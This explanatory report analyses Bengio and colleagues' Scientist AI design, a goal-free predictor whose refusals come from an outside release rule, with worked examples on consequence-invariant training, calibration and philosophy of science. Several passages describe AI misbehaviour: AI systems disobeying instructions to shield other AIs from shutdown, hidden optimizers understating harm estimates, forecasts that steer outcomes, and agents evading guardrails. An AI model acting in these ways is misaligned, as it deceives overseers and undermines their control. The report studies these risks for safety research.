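# Placing refusal rules outside a goal-free AI predictor

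## What a goal-free predictor is, and why its answers need a gate

A goal-free predictor is an AI model whose only job is to estimate how probable a claim is. Its developers never reward it for the effects of its answers. Developers of most leading AI systems instead train a model to imitate human text, then reward it for responses that people approve of or for completing tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and neural network pioneer, thinks this training can leave a model with goals that nobody chose. His alternative, Scientist AI, confines the model to prediction. A policy layer makes every decision, including whether to withhold an answer. This layer is code around the predictor that people write and can audit. The release rule is the written condition an answer must meet before that code releases it.

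Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call the predictor "disinterested" because it has no stake in which outcomes follow from its answers. The paper presents a theoretical argument, with definitions, requirements and a theorem, but no trained system.

### From a question to a probability

Suppose someone asks whether a certain genetic change would let an animal virus spread between people. The predictor cannot take the question in that form. It takes a context and a statement that is either true or false, here "change M lets virus V spread between people", and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which should be the probability of the statement given the context and everything in the training data.

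Bayes' rule defines the probability of a statement given the data. Suppose the statement starts with a probability of 0.2, the prior, and the data include a laboratory measurement that would turn up 90% of the time if the statement is true and 10% if it is false. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching figure gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for true and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for false. The first product is about 69% of the total, so the probability after the measurement, the posterior, is about 0.69. The training target in the 2026 paper is the result of the same calculation over a very large family of causal models of the world and a fixed dataset. Exact calculation on that scale is generally infeasible, so a trained predictor can only approximate the result.

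*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares such a posterior to the vote of a committee of wise people who hold different theories of the world. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. Each member gives a probability, and the votes are weighted by how plausible each theory is given the prior and the data.

Bengio and colleagues call this target honest because it depends only on the prior, the data and the class of models, and not on any preference about the effects of answering. An honest posterior can still give a false statement high probability if the prior is poor or the data are thin. The predictor's 0.69 can therefore be wrong either because it departs from the honest posterior or because it matches one that is itself wrong. The safety argument by Bengio and colleagues addresses only the first kind of error.

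The data also need preparation, because most writing consists of people's claims. A forum post asserting that change M works is recorded as the fact that a named source posted it on a certain date. Whether M works remains an open variable, and the predictor has to assign it a probability. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proofs have their content recorded as fact. This sorting, called "contextualization", is meant to make the model explain what people write without learning to imitate them. A second learned component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that bear on a query, such as "the altered virus binds to human cells". The predictor rates each statement, and an average over several sets of statements can replace its first quick estimate.

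### From a probability to a release

The predictor's answer, 0.69, now goes to the policy layer, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold. Before anything reaches the user, the policy layer uses the predictor again, this time as a guardrail, to estimate the risk of releasing the answer. The designers have already described a harm event, H, such as "an engineered virus causes an epidemic". The policy layer queries the predictor for the probability of H if the system releases 0.69 and the probability of H if it releases nothing. If the first probability exceeds the second by a preset amount, the user gets "no prediction". Otherwise, the user gets 0.69. The deployed output is whatever the policy layer releases, either the number or "no prediction".

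Suppose the estimated probability of an epidemic is 0.001 if the answer is released and 0.0001 if it is not. The rule compares the two estimates in log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1−*p*), for an event with probability *p*. The log-odds are −6.9 with release and −9.2 without. Releasing the answer therefore raises the log-odds by 2.3, which corresponds to about a tenfold increase in the odds. If the designers had set the cutoff at an increase of 1, the policy layer would withhold the answer.

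The rise in probability is only 0.0009. Adding the same 0.0009 to an even chance would shift the log-odds by less than 0.004. A rule in log-odds therefore catches an answer that makes a rare catastrophe ten times likelier, where a rule in plain probabilities might let it through because the difference is so small. The drawback is that the log-odds rule withholds some answers needlessly, because it gives the same weight to a tenfold rise from one in a million, or from any probability down to a floor that the designers set.

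Both harm queries concern what would happen if the system acted in a certain way, not what one could infer from seeing it act. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. Suppose the policy layer has so far released answers about viruses only to vetted laboratories. News that it released another would then be evidence that the person asking is harmless, so the system's earlier caution would lower a harm estimate based on that news.

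To block this inference, the predictor must treat a released answer as an intervention, a value that someone sets from outside, written with the operator do(·). Adding an intervention to a query may change the predictor's estimates about the future but not about the past, so its estimates of who the user is and what they want the answer for stay the same.

Some answers also change what they predict. For example, a published price forecast moves the market. The policy layer then searches for a number that the predictor would still return once that number is public. There may be several such numbers, or none, and the choice then has to follow explicit, audited criteria. The virus query does not have this problem, because biology does not respond to forecasts.

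### Why an honest answer still needs a gate

The predictor cannot refuse to answer, because it is defined as a function that assigns every permitted query a number strictly between 0 and 1. Only the deployed output can be blank, and it carries an extra bit to mark when it is. An answer of 0.5 would not work as a refusal, because it means that the statement is as likely to be true as false.

Bengio and colleagues would not put this function in front of users directly because it could lead to misuse. They don't elaborate, but the reasoning is easy to infer. Honesty in their sense means that an answer matches the evidence, and an accurate answer about the virus is as useful to a terrorist as to a vaccine researcher. Better training makes it more useful to both. Bengio made the broader point to *Fortune* that even a safe method can be misused in the wrong hands, according to Infobae's *Uno de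 los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026).

Limiting the output to probabilities gives little protection. A patient user can ask about a procedure one step at a time and keep whichever version of each step scores highest. The paper also claims that, in principle, a good enough predictor of this kind can be used to recover the next-word predictions of an ordinary language model. Something other than the predictor's own training has to stop certain answers, because rewarding the model for preventing harm would break the design's central rule that no training signal may depend on what the model's answers cause.

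The gate can also serve as a guardrail that screens the actions of a different AI, which is the use press accounts of the project usually describe. When an agent proposes to run a command or send a message, the predictor estimates the probability of harm, and code blocks the action if the risk is too high. One example in the 2026 paper is a mental-health chatbot whose replies a guardrail would check for gradual harm to users over many turns.

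Screening an agent is harder than screening the predictor's own answers, because the agent may have goals and may search for actions that evade the check. Blocking an agent is also less clearly safe. Withholding an answer normally leaves the world as it was, but an agent that stops halfway through a job can leave damage behind, so Bengio and colleagues want a conservative default action ready for such settings. They add that a policy layer that calls on an untrusted agent may make the whole system agentic even though the predictor is not. They leave the safety of agents built on top of the predictor to future work. The rest of this report concerns the gate on the predictor's own answers, which is the arrangement their theorem covers.

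### From a Bayesian oracle to LawZero

The gate was first applied to agents, in the August 2024 paper. Bengio and colleagues asked whether a system that keeps Bayesian beliefs about the world could veto an agent's dangerous actions. They worried that a theory predicting harm could be true but have too little weight to affect the average much. Suppose that theories with a combined weight of 95% put the chance of harm at 0.001, while a single theory with a weight of 5% puts it at 0.6. The weighted average is about 0.03, which is far too low if the single theory is true.

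Their remedy was to pick the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm, here the lone one, and to use its 0.6 as a ceiling. They proved that, with enough independent observations from a fixed source, the ceiling is at least as high as the true probability of harm if the true theory had some weight in the prior. They left open how to turn such results into a working guardrail. The 2026 release rule is less cautious. It uses the vote itself, so a minority theory raises the harm estimate only in proportion to its weight, and it relies on a conservative cutoff to allow for estimation error.

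In February 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) gave the name Scientist AI to a full proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which argues for it without equations. They expected it to serve as a tool for human scientists, a guardrail on AI agents and an aid for building even more capable systems safely. The paper treats screening the system's own predictions as an optional addition, in which a second instance could withhold a forecast that would, for example, sway an election. By 2026 this screening had become central to the formal argument.

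Bengio announced LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that would build the system, on 3 June 2025, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that it had $30 million in starting funds and a research team of over a dozen. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine article, gives $40 million, presumably in Canadian dollars. LawZero announced the safety paper on 2 July 2026 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, and the current version is dated 14 July. The paper supplies the mathematics missing from the 2025 proposal, most importantly a bound on the chance that training produces a predictor that is dangerous even behind the gate.

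On 16 September 2026, the governments of Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding for LawZero to pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada (LawZero, 2026). BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, wrote that LawZero had "secured" the 300 million, but LawZero described that sum as a maximum in its own release.

As of late November 2026, there is no Scientist AI that an outsider could test. LawZero's *Research* page describes the system as in development and lists papers but no released model. One of those papers reports experiments on whether existing open models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families can detect disturbances to their internal activations, but these are ordinary language models with none of the training described above. According to Be Giant, writing in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first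 working products in 2027, and they will first be used to screen the actions of other companies' systems.

The design in the safety paper thus has not been built, and some parts of it are unfinished. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but give no complete algorithm. They leave finding an efficient way to approximate the honest posterior, with calibrated uncertainty, to future work. In practice, nobody can directly compute either of the two quantities in their safety bound. They argue that both are small but offer no measurements.

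The first demonstrations may not settle much of this. According to TRT World, Bengio said at the launch that LawZero would start from open-source models to show that the method works, then seek the money to train at the scale of the leading systems. The safety paper specifies a predictor that does not start from a pretrained language model, although it says experiments that do could count as evidence for the approach. If the 2027 products are built on a pretrained model, they will test a variant of the design that may have inherited the habits of imitation that contextualization is meant to prevent.

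## Why refusal is not trained into the predictor

Developers usually teach a language model to refuse by rewarding it for declining hazardous requests. This tendency is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. Bengio and his co-authors leave this step out because of how they think AI systems acquire goals.

Bengio and colleagues argue that scoring a model by what its answers cause will favour models whose answers steer events. Training a model to avoid harm scores it by what its answers cause, so they conclude that developers should not train even a preference against harm into the predictor. They exclude any reward for downstream effects, including a reward for outcomes in which the harm event does not happen.

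A model that disfavours epidemics is not necessarily safer than an indifferent one, because withholding information is only one way to make an epidemic less likely. A model rewarded for epidemic-free outcomes could also tell a virologist that change M does not work when it does, exaggerate the dangers of another laboratory's project, or give its operators false reasons to keep it running. These tactics earn the same reward as an honest refusal if they prevent epidemics equally well.

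Bengio defended the premise about steering in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He blamed both reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, and the imitation of human text. His example of a drive copied from humans was "peer-preservation", where AI systems disobey instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain by reward-seeking, because protecting another system brings the first one no obvious benefit. He also conceded that nobody can guarantee that current methods will fail. The premise therefore describes a tendency, and the reason to keep refusal out of training is to avoid adding to a risk of unknown size.

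### What the training rule forbids

Bengio and colleagues want training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that no signal rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of deploying its answers. Their plain-language version, Requirement 3.36, covers the objective (the score that training is meant to improve), the update rule (which changes the model's weights), and the rule for choosing among checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages). None of these may favour or penalize a predictor because of the consequences of its answers, whether those consequences are actual, predicted or merely desired.

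The part about checkpoints is needed because a laboratory can select a predictor based on its effects without changing any weights in response to harm. For example, it could deploy ten checkpoints for a week each and keep the one with the fewest harmful incidents.

Developers must still train the predictor to forecast consequences, because the release rule relies on forecasts of harm. The training objective can penalize a wrong forecast of an epidemic, but not the epidemic itself. If the system's answers later have visible effects, developers may add records of those effects to a larger dataset and train a new model on it, leaving the current model unchanged.

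Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping the two kinds of learning apart by splitting the objective. One part fits explanations to the data, and the other trains forecasts that build on those explanations. A "stop-gradient" instruction makes the software treat the explanations as fixed while it adjusts the forecasts. An error in a forecast about an epidemic then cannot change what the model has learned about how viruses work. Bengio and colleagues have not yet checked whether this also meets the stricter, mathematical version of the requirement.

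### A symmetry test for training

The mathematical version tests whether training treats possible futures evenly. It uses relabellings of possible worlds that Bengio and colleagues call consequence shuffles. Each one is reversible, leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event. For example, if someone will flip a fair coin after the system goes into use, a shuffle can swap heads and tails in every possible world. The swap preserves prior probabilities because both sides are equally likely.

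A predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives the same number for a query and its relabelled version. An objective is invariant if it scores each predictor the same as that predictor's relabelled version. A training process is invariant if a step from one predictor to another is as likely as the matching step between their relabelled versions.

The honest posterior passes the test because it depends only on the prior and the data, and a shuffle changes neither. A half-trained predictor will almost certainly fail because its errors are asymmetric. Bengio and colleagues therefore require symmetry only in the objective and the training process.

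Their main example, Example 5.6, also shows why accuracy alone cannot rule out steering. A marker sits on a line of whole numbers and moves one step left or right each turn. The system publishes a probability that the next step goes right, and this forecast influences the step. Any value it publishes from 1/4 to 3/4 becomes the true probability, so every forecast in that range is perfectly accurate. A predictor could therefore drive the marker towards +10 by publishing 0.75 whenever the marker is below 10 and 0.25 whenever it is above, and no test of accuracy would detect the steering.

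The symmetry test does catch it. The relevant shuffle is a mirror at zero, which swaps left and right and flips the random draws and the published forecasts to match. Let *b*(*z*) be the forecast at position *z* minus 1/2, so that a positive value pushes the marker right. An invariant predictor must satisfy

*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*).

The plan for reaching +10 has a push of +1/4 at 3, 0 and −3. The equation requires opposite pushes at 3 and −3 and no push at 0, so no consequence-invariant predictor can carry out this plan.

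The equation allows other kinds of steering. For example, a predictor can always drive the marker back to 0, pushing left at 3 and right at −3, or drive it to +10 from the positive side and to −10 from the negative side. The example also assumes a prior that treats the possible forecasts evenly. In a second example, the positions form a circle, and a random offset added after deployment sets the starting point. No position is special, so an invariant predictor cannot favour any of them.

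The protection the symmetry gives depends on how many shuffles map an outcome to a separate, equally likely counterpart that the query language can express. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. It matters for the harms they care about, such as an epidemic, which has no obvious counterpart in the way that left has right.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the test still works at a finer level. Future randomness consists of equally likely draws, so a shuffle can exchange draws that lead to a preferred outcome for draws that lead elsewhere. An objective that rewards the preferred outcome would then score the two relabelled twins differently and fail the test. The argument is informal, and they leave the exact relation between the two versions of the requirement to future work. They also concede that the mathematical version is hard to certify from a model's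 behaviour. In practice, reviewers will probably rely mostly on the plain version, because they can check much of it by reading the training code.

### Refusals taught from labelled examples

The premise that harm training scores a model by consequences is the weaker of the two. If reviewers mark each of 10,000 questions "answer" or "refuse" and developers train the model to reproduce the marks, the model learns which questions get refusals much as a spam filter learns which messages are spam. Nobody measures or simulates the consequences of an answer, such as an epidemic.

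Training on "refuse" labels breaks Requirement 3.36 on a broad reading. The requirement also covers predicted consequences, and each label adds to the objective a reviewer's forecast of the harm an answer might lead to. On a narrow reading, the training is allowed because the code contains only fixed labels, which are data like any other. The wording somewhat favours the narrow reading, because it prohibits an "algorithmic signal" based on consequences, and the algorithm here has no information about them.

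The mathematical version does not support the broad reading. A shuffle does not change anything the past has settled. Whether change M lets virus V spread is a fixed fact of biology that already affects laboratory results, so every shuffle maps that question to itself. An invariant objective would therefore stay invariant if it also penalized answering that question. Labels could break the symmetry only on questions about future events, for instance if reviewers marked one event "refuse" and its equally likely counterpart "answer".

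Labelled refusals thus break the purpose of the requirement, though arguably not its wording. They clearly break Requirement 3.34, which says the training objective must reach its minimum only when the predictor matches the honest posterior on every query. A model trained to say 0.5 about change M when the evidence supports 0.7 has a different target. This is a stronger reason to keep refusal out of the predictor, because it holds whether or not refusal training creates goals.

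A developer might try to leave the model's probabilities alone by adding a separate "refuse" output. If that output has its own weights, it is a filter outside the predictor that uses a neural network instead of a written rule. If it shares weights with the predictor, training on refusal examples also changes the internal features that the probabilities depend on.

In this design, developers could instead record each label as a claim, such as "reviewer A marked this question 'refuse' on 3 May". The predictor could then estimate how reviewers would mark a new question, and the policy layer could use that estimate in deciding whether to refuse. The labels would not be targets for the predictor's own answers.

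### What a harm penalty does to the probabilities

A predictor is calibrated if about 70% of the statements it rates at 0.7 turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability. Penalizing the predictor for harm during training destroys its calibration, even if it never develops anything like a goal.

Suppose training scores a reported probability *q* by its squared error, and the evidence supports a probability of *p*. The expected error is (*q* − *p*)² plus a term that *q* does not affect, so the best report is *p*. Now add a harm penalty of *k* times *q*, on the theory that confident answers about dangerous methods do more damage. The model then minimizes

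(*q* − *p*)² + *kq*.

The slope of this expression is 2(*q* − *p*) + *k*, which is zero when *q* = *p* − *k*/2. With *p* = 0.7 and *k* = 0.4, the best report is 0.5. It gives a loss of 0.24, with 0.04 from the error and 0.20 from the penalty. The honest report of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.28.

A vaccine researcher cannot tell this 0.5 from an estimate made without the penalty, so she would conclude that the evidence on change M is evenly balanced. If every answer carried the same known penalty, she could add 0.2 back, but a useful harm penalty has to vary with the question. Even a known penalty loses information about low probabilities, because with *k* = 0.4 the best report is 0 for every *p* up to 0.2.

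Unequal weights have a similar effect. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues wrote that a classifier has a preference if its training artificially gives one class twice the weight of another. This preference biases the classifier's probabilities. Under the usual logarithmic score, doubling the weight on "true" moves the best-scoring probability from *p* to 2*p*/(1 + *p*), so the classifier would report an even chance as 0.67.

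The bias also affects the harm estimates that the release rule uses. Suppose a user asks how to keep virus V stable in storage, and the answer is dangerous only if change M works. The chance of an epidemic is 0.002 if the system withholds the answer. Releasing it adds 0.006 if M works and nothing otherwise. With the honest probability of 0.7 for M, the estimated chance of an epidemic on release is 0.0062, a rise of 1.14 in log-odds. With the distorted 0.5, it is 0.005, a rise of 0.92. If the per-answer cutoff is a rise of 1, the policy layer withholds the answer when it uses the honest predictor but releases it when it uses the predictor trained to avoid harm.

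The damage is more direct if the penalty depends on the model's own harm estimates, because the easiest way to reduce the penalty is to lower those estimates. The same formula applies, and an honest estimate of 0.0062 falls to zero once *k* reaches 0.0124. Training that penalised harmful incidents but not withholding could produce the opposite error, because it would favour exaggerated harm estimates that block nearly everything. Developers could not correct these errors by moving the cutoff, since their size and direction would depend on the details of training and could vary between questions. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio compared a guardrail that might be dishonest to a corruptible prison guard.

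The derivation assumes that training reaches the best possible score and that the penalty acts directly on the reported probability. Refusal training on real language models fits these assumptions less neatly, so evidence of how it affects their calibration in practice is also useful.

### Evidence from post-trained language models

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which gives a base model. Post-training then shapes its answers through instruction tuning on examples of good responses and often further training on human preferences. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, and both kinds of post-training hurt calibration even when they improve accuracy.

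*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested the claim on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The experiments covered four question-answering datasets and three styles of response, and measured calibration on the meaning of an answer rather than its exact words. Size made little difference to how well calibrated base models were, and even those with a billion parameters or fewer did well, but post-training could break this calibration.

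The study also compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with instruction tuning, and one with instruction tuning followed by direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Comparing versions of one model separates the effect of post-training from differences between model families. However, base models were systematically underconfident when they reasoned step by step before answering, so a model can be miscalibrated even if nobody rewarded it for pleasing people.

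Researchers disagree more about what causes the damage to calibration than about the damage itself. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in the chat format, in which the model plays an assistant, so the format itself might be responsible. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* attributes part of the problem to the format, citing evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by the user. This evidence is relevant to a design in which a predictor helps to judge its own answers, although the goal-free predictor would rate statements rather than play a character in a conversation.

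Scoring is another likely cause. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* also notes. A guess with a 30% chance of being correct therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Training towards such a score unintentionally favours confident guesses.

There is also evidence that reinforcement learning need not hurt calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used the model's own token-level confidence as the reward, with no human labels. In tests on two sets of arithmetic problems and two multiple-choice sets, this improved calibration without reducing accuracy, and poorly calibrated models improved substantially on both. The result counts against blaming reinforcement learning itself and fits the narrower claim that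 the effect on calibration depends on what the reward measures. A reward based on the model's internal confidence does not depend on the effects of its answers in the world.

Other researchers try to correct the miscalibration. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) optimizes calibration directly during fine-tuning, on the grounds that training itself causes the problem. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the original model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version. If these methods work reliably, calibration becomes a weaker reason to keep refusal out of training. However, the second method still requires keeping the original model without post-training.

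This evidence shows that post-training aimed at other qualities often shifts a model's probabilities. Because it concerns instruction and preference training as a whole, it doesn't show whether refusal examples alone would do so, or by how much. Testing that would require training the same base model with and without refusal examples, then comparing the two versions' calibration on hazardous and harmless topics.

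Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the early versions of LawZero's products would be rough systems to which the mathematics probably does not apply, because they will not meet all its conditions. If LawZero builds them on post-trained models, it may have to repair the models' calibration before it can rely on their harm estimates.

### A rule that people can read and change

A written release rule is also easier to audit than refusals learned from examples. An auditor can read the rule's description of the harm event and its cutoff, and can check a refusal against the two harm estimates behind it. Learned refusals have no written rule behind them, so an auditor can only test the model with questions and guess where the boundary lies.

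The rule is also easier to change. If a laboratory decides that a cutoff of 1 is too permissive, it can change the number to 0.5 without changing the predictor. To change a learned refusal, it would have to collect new examples, retrain the model and check that no other answers had shifted.

Keeping refusal out of the predictor matters most after an accident. Developers can respond by tightening the release rule, which doesn't change how the predictor forms its estimates. Retraining the predictor until the harmful answers stop would select it for its effects, which consequence-invariant training forbids.

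An auditor can follow the comparison between two harm estimates, but can't as easily follow how the neural network produced them. Code outside the model is also easy to delete. Bengio acknowledged in the 80,000 Hours interview that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail.

### Is accurate prediction already a goal?

A familiar argument in AI safety is that almost any persistent goal gives a capable system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. Accuracy could be such a goal, and a system pursuing it might try to make the world more predictable or to control the data people use to judge it.

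Bengio and colleagues reply that the training data are fixed before the predictor is used. Nothing it does afterwards can improve its score in that training run. The predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes it harder to carry out a long plan.

The reply works for the training signal, but accuracy does not always determine a single answer. In the random walk, many forecasts are equally accurate once published. The policy layer then has to select one, for example the one with the lowest predicted harm. The choice still affects the world, but people can inspect how the system makes it.

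The system may also search databases or run programs, and a learned component may choose which searches to make. Bengio and colleagues want the training of that component to count a call as successful if it improves the predictor's objective. The component takes actions and is rewarded for reducing error, so accuracy is its goal in the ordinary sense. The objection therefore has more force against a predictor with learned tools than against one that only answers questions, even though they limit tool calls to those that reduce error on the current query.

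### The chess classifier

In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues contrasted a chess-playing AI, which is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, with a classifier trained only to assign accurate probabilities. Critics object that the contrast depends on how the systems are labeled. A classifier trained to rate chess moves by quality can be turned into a chess player, without changing anything inside it, by always playing the move it rates highest.

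This is correct about the whole system, and Bengio and colleagues grant it. They note that even a language model with no post-training can pursue goals if the code around it supplies them, and that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and then doing it. Bengio now presents this as an opportunity, telling 80,000 Hours that LawZero's next step after the guardrail is an agent built by asking an honest predictor which actions would achieve a user's goal safely.

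The objection is less convincing as a claim about the predictor. If someone reverses the code so that it plays the lowest-rated move, the classifier gives the same ratings as before and the system loses. A model trained by playing through the reversed code, with a reward for each win, would learn to give good moves low ratings because those ratings produce wins. Its ratings depend on what they will cause, whereas the classifier's depend on the quality of the moves. Consequence-invariant training aims to produce models like the classifier.

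The difference is also one of degree, because a training signal can depend on outcomes more or less directly, and over seconds or years. A reviewer's "refuse" label is much closer to the classifier's end of this range than a reward based on actual epidemics is. The 2025 proposal also describes agency as a matter of degree, but its chess example makes the boundary look sharper.

### Could a hidden optimizer arise anyway?

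Even if training doesn't reward steering, it might by chance produce a network with a hidden optimizer, an internal process that selects outputs to serve some goal. Such a network could be accurate on nearly everything and misreport harm only where doing so served that goal.

Bengio and colleagues answer that a perfectly trained predictor would not understate harm, because it would equal the honest posterior. In an imperfectly trained predictor, a hidden optimizer would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. They argue that few predictors with a given training loss have such a pattern of errors, and that nothing in training favors them. From this they derive a bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor.

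They also expect the Explainer to help. An auditor might find a hidden goal in the stated reasoning if the goal shaped that reasoning. If the stated reasoning omitted the goal, the probabilities should be inconsistent, which the objective penalizes. But they concede that a network could hold beliefs that are never expressed in words, and that this problem is only partly solved.

The reply makes a hidden optimizer less likely, though nobody has measured by how much, and it does not rule one out. A reader may reasonably doubt that their rarity among untrained networks is much evidence about highly capable trained ones. That doubt is still not a reason to train refusal into the predictor, because the rarity argument works only if any link between the training signal and dangerous behaviour is accidental and weak. A harm penalty would create a deliberate link, and it would act on the estimates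 that a dangerous predictor has to get wrong.

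## Whether stating a probability can be kept apart from deciding

The case for an outside release rule assumes that a system can state how likely something is without deciding what to do about it. Philosophers of science debated the same assumption about human scientists in the 1950s. They were not writing about AI, and Bengio and colleagues do not cite their debate, so each application of their arguments to the predictor below is this report's own inference.

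### Rudner on accepting a hypothesis

Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that ethical judgments are part of the scientific method. His argument rests on the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses, not on the weaker points that they choose their topics and have human biases. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

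Simple decision theory puts numbers on this. Suppose that using a sound batch is worth 1 unit and using a bad one costs *L* units. If the batch is sound with probability *p*, using it is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive when

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

The probability threshold is 0.8 if a bad batch of buckles does 4 units of harm, and 0.999 if a bad batch of the drug does 999. An inspector who reports only "the batch is sound" has already applied such a threshold, and so has judged how much harm a bad batch would do.

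### Jeffrey's division of labour

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgments, but denied that scientists should accept hypotheses. He suggested that their job is to assign probabilities to them. His main reason was that no single decision to accept a hypothesis can suit everyone who relies on it. For example, a doctor vaccinating children and a vet vaccinating pet monkeys might both rely on the hypothesis that a vaccine contains no active polio virus.

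Suppose a bad dose does 999 units of harm to a child and 19 to a monkey. The doctor should then use the vaccine only if the probability that a dose is good is at least 0.999, while the vet's threshold is 0.95. If the tests support a probability of 0.99, the vet should use the vaccine and the doctor should not. Applying the doctor's threshold to both would leave the doctor's decision unchanged and make the vet wrongly reject the vaccine. A scientist who reports 0.99 lets each of them apply their own threshold and choose correctly.

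In the same way, the predictor states a probability and the policy layer decides whether to refuse. One predictor could serve both a vetted vaccine laboratory and a public website, with a different refusal cutoff for each. It would serve neither well if a harm penalty had distorted its probabilities. This is a reason to keep the predictor and the policy layer separate even if training with such a penalty never gives a model goals.

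### Is reporting a probability also an acceptance?

Rudner had already answered this proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, and that accepting this hypothesis also requires a value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he considered this one of the most serious objections to his view and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

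The predictor can follow Jeffrey's reply. For a given prior and dataset, the correct posterior is a mathematical fact, and Bengio and colleagues let the predictor rate statements about it, such as "the posterior probability that change M works is below 0.8". It can therefore give a probability that its own figure is right, and then a probability that this second figure is right. Eventually the policy layer has to use some number without checking it further. So Rudner is right that somebody accepts a figure, but the predictor doesn't have to. People do so when they judge the predictor accurate enough to use and write code that relies on its figures.

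Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Part of her case is about the form in which they must communicate their results. The predictor also has to report in a fixed form, as a binary number with a set number of digits, never exactly 0 or 1. With ten digits, the smallest number it could report is 1/1024, or about 0.001. It would have to report harm probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001 as the same number, despite the tenfold difference. Adding digits easily fixes this, but an engineer has to know which risks matter in order to choose how many digits to use.

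### Douglas on the choices behind the number

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied the argument to earlier stages of research, finding inductive risk in choosing methods, classifying data and interpreting results. Inductive risk is the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In a later handbook chapter, *Values in Science*, Douglas treats it as a challenge to the ideal of value-free science itself, not only to how well scientists live up to that ideal.

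Her examples come from cancer studies of dioxins, a group of widespread pollutants. A stricter test of statistical significance gives fewer false alarms but misses more real harm. Reducing both kinds of error takes a better experiment or more animals, and a two-year study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million. Classifying the results also took judgment. Pathologists evaluated the same rat liver slides from a 1978 study three times and reported different numbers of tumours. In the third evaluation, seven experts settled disagreements by majority vote. Calling every borderline slide harmless would risk weak regulation, while calling every one malignant would risk needless costs to industry.

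Douglas does not allow values to stand in for evidence. A pathologist must not see a tumour because she wants to see one, but when the evidence leaves room for error, she has to consider which error would be worse. Douglas calls this an indirect role for values. Against Jeffrey, she argues that public decision-makers cannot weigh these early risks themselves because they never learn of them.

Consequence-invariant training excludes the direct role from the predictor, because the predictor is trained not to favour an answer for its effects. The indirect role is still possible, because people have to choose the data, the amount of computation, the safety margin and the prior.

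### Data, computation and margins

Choosing the data is part of designing the predictor. Contextualization handles part of Douglas's problem well. If it records a diagnosis as "pathologist A classified slide 17 as malignant", the predictor can treat disagreement among pathologists as something to explain, and nobody has to settle the diagnosis first.

Someone still has to decide which records count as direct measurements. If someone mistakenly records a claim as a measurement, the predictor treats it as true, whereas a measurement recorded as a claim only carries less weight. Bengio and colleagues want doubtful cases recorded as claims, which is a sensible default that rests on a judgment about which mistake is worse.

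Deciding when to stop training is also part of building the predictor. The rule against choosing a checkpoint for its effects does not determine how much error developers should tolerate. Rudner would say that depends on how serious the mistakes would be.

Bengio and colleagues openly bring the stakes into training by requiring that queries about the harm event make up at least a set share of it. They also write that the choice of harm event affects only the guardrail and their analysis, which does not quite fit with this requirement. A predictor whose designers name an epidemic as the harm event will get more training on epidemics than one whose designers name a financial crash. Both are trained toward the same honest posterior, but until they reach it, they will probably make errors on different questions. This is a reasonable use of what Douglas calls the indirect role of values.

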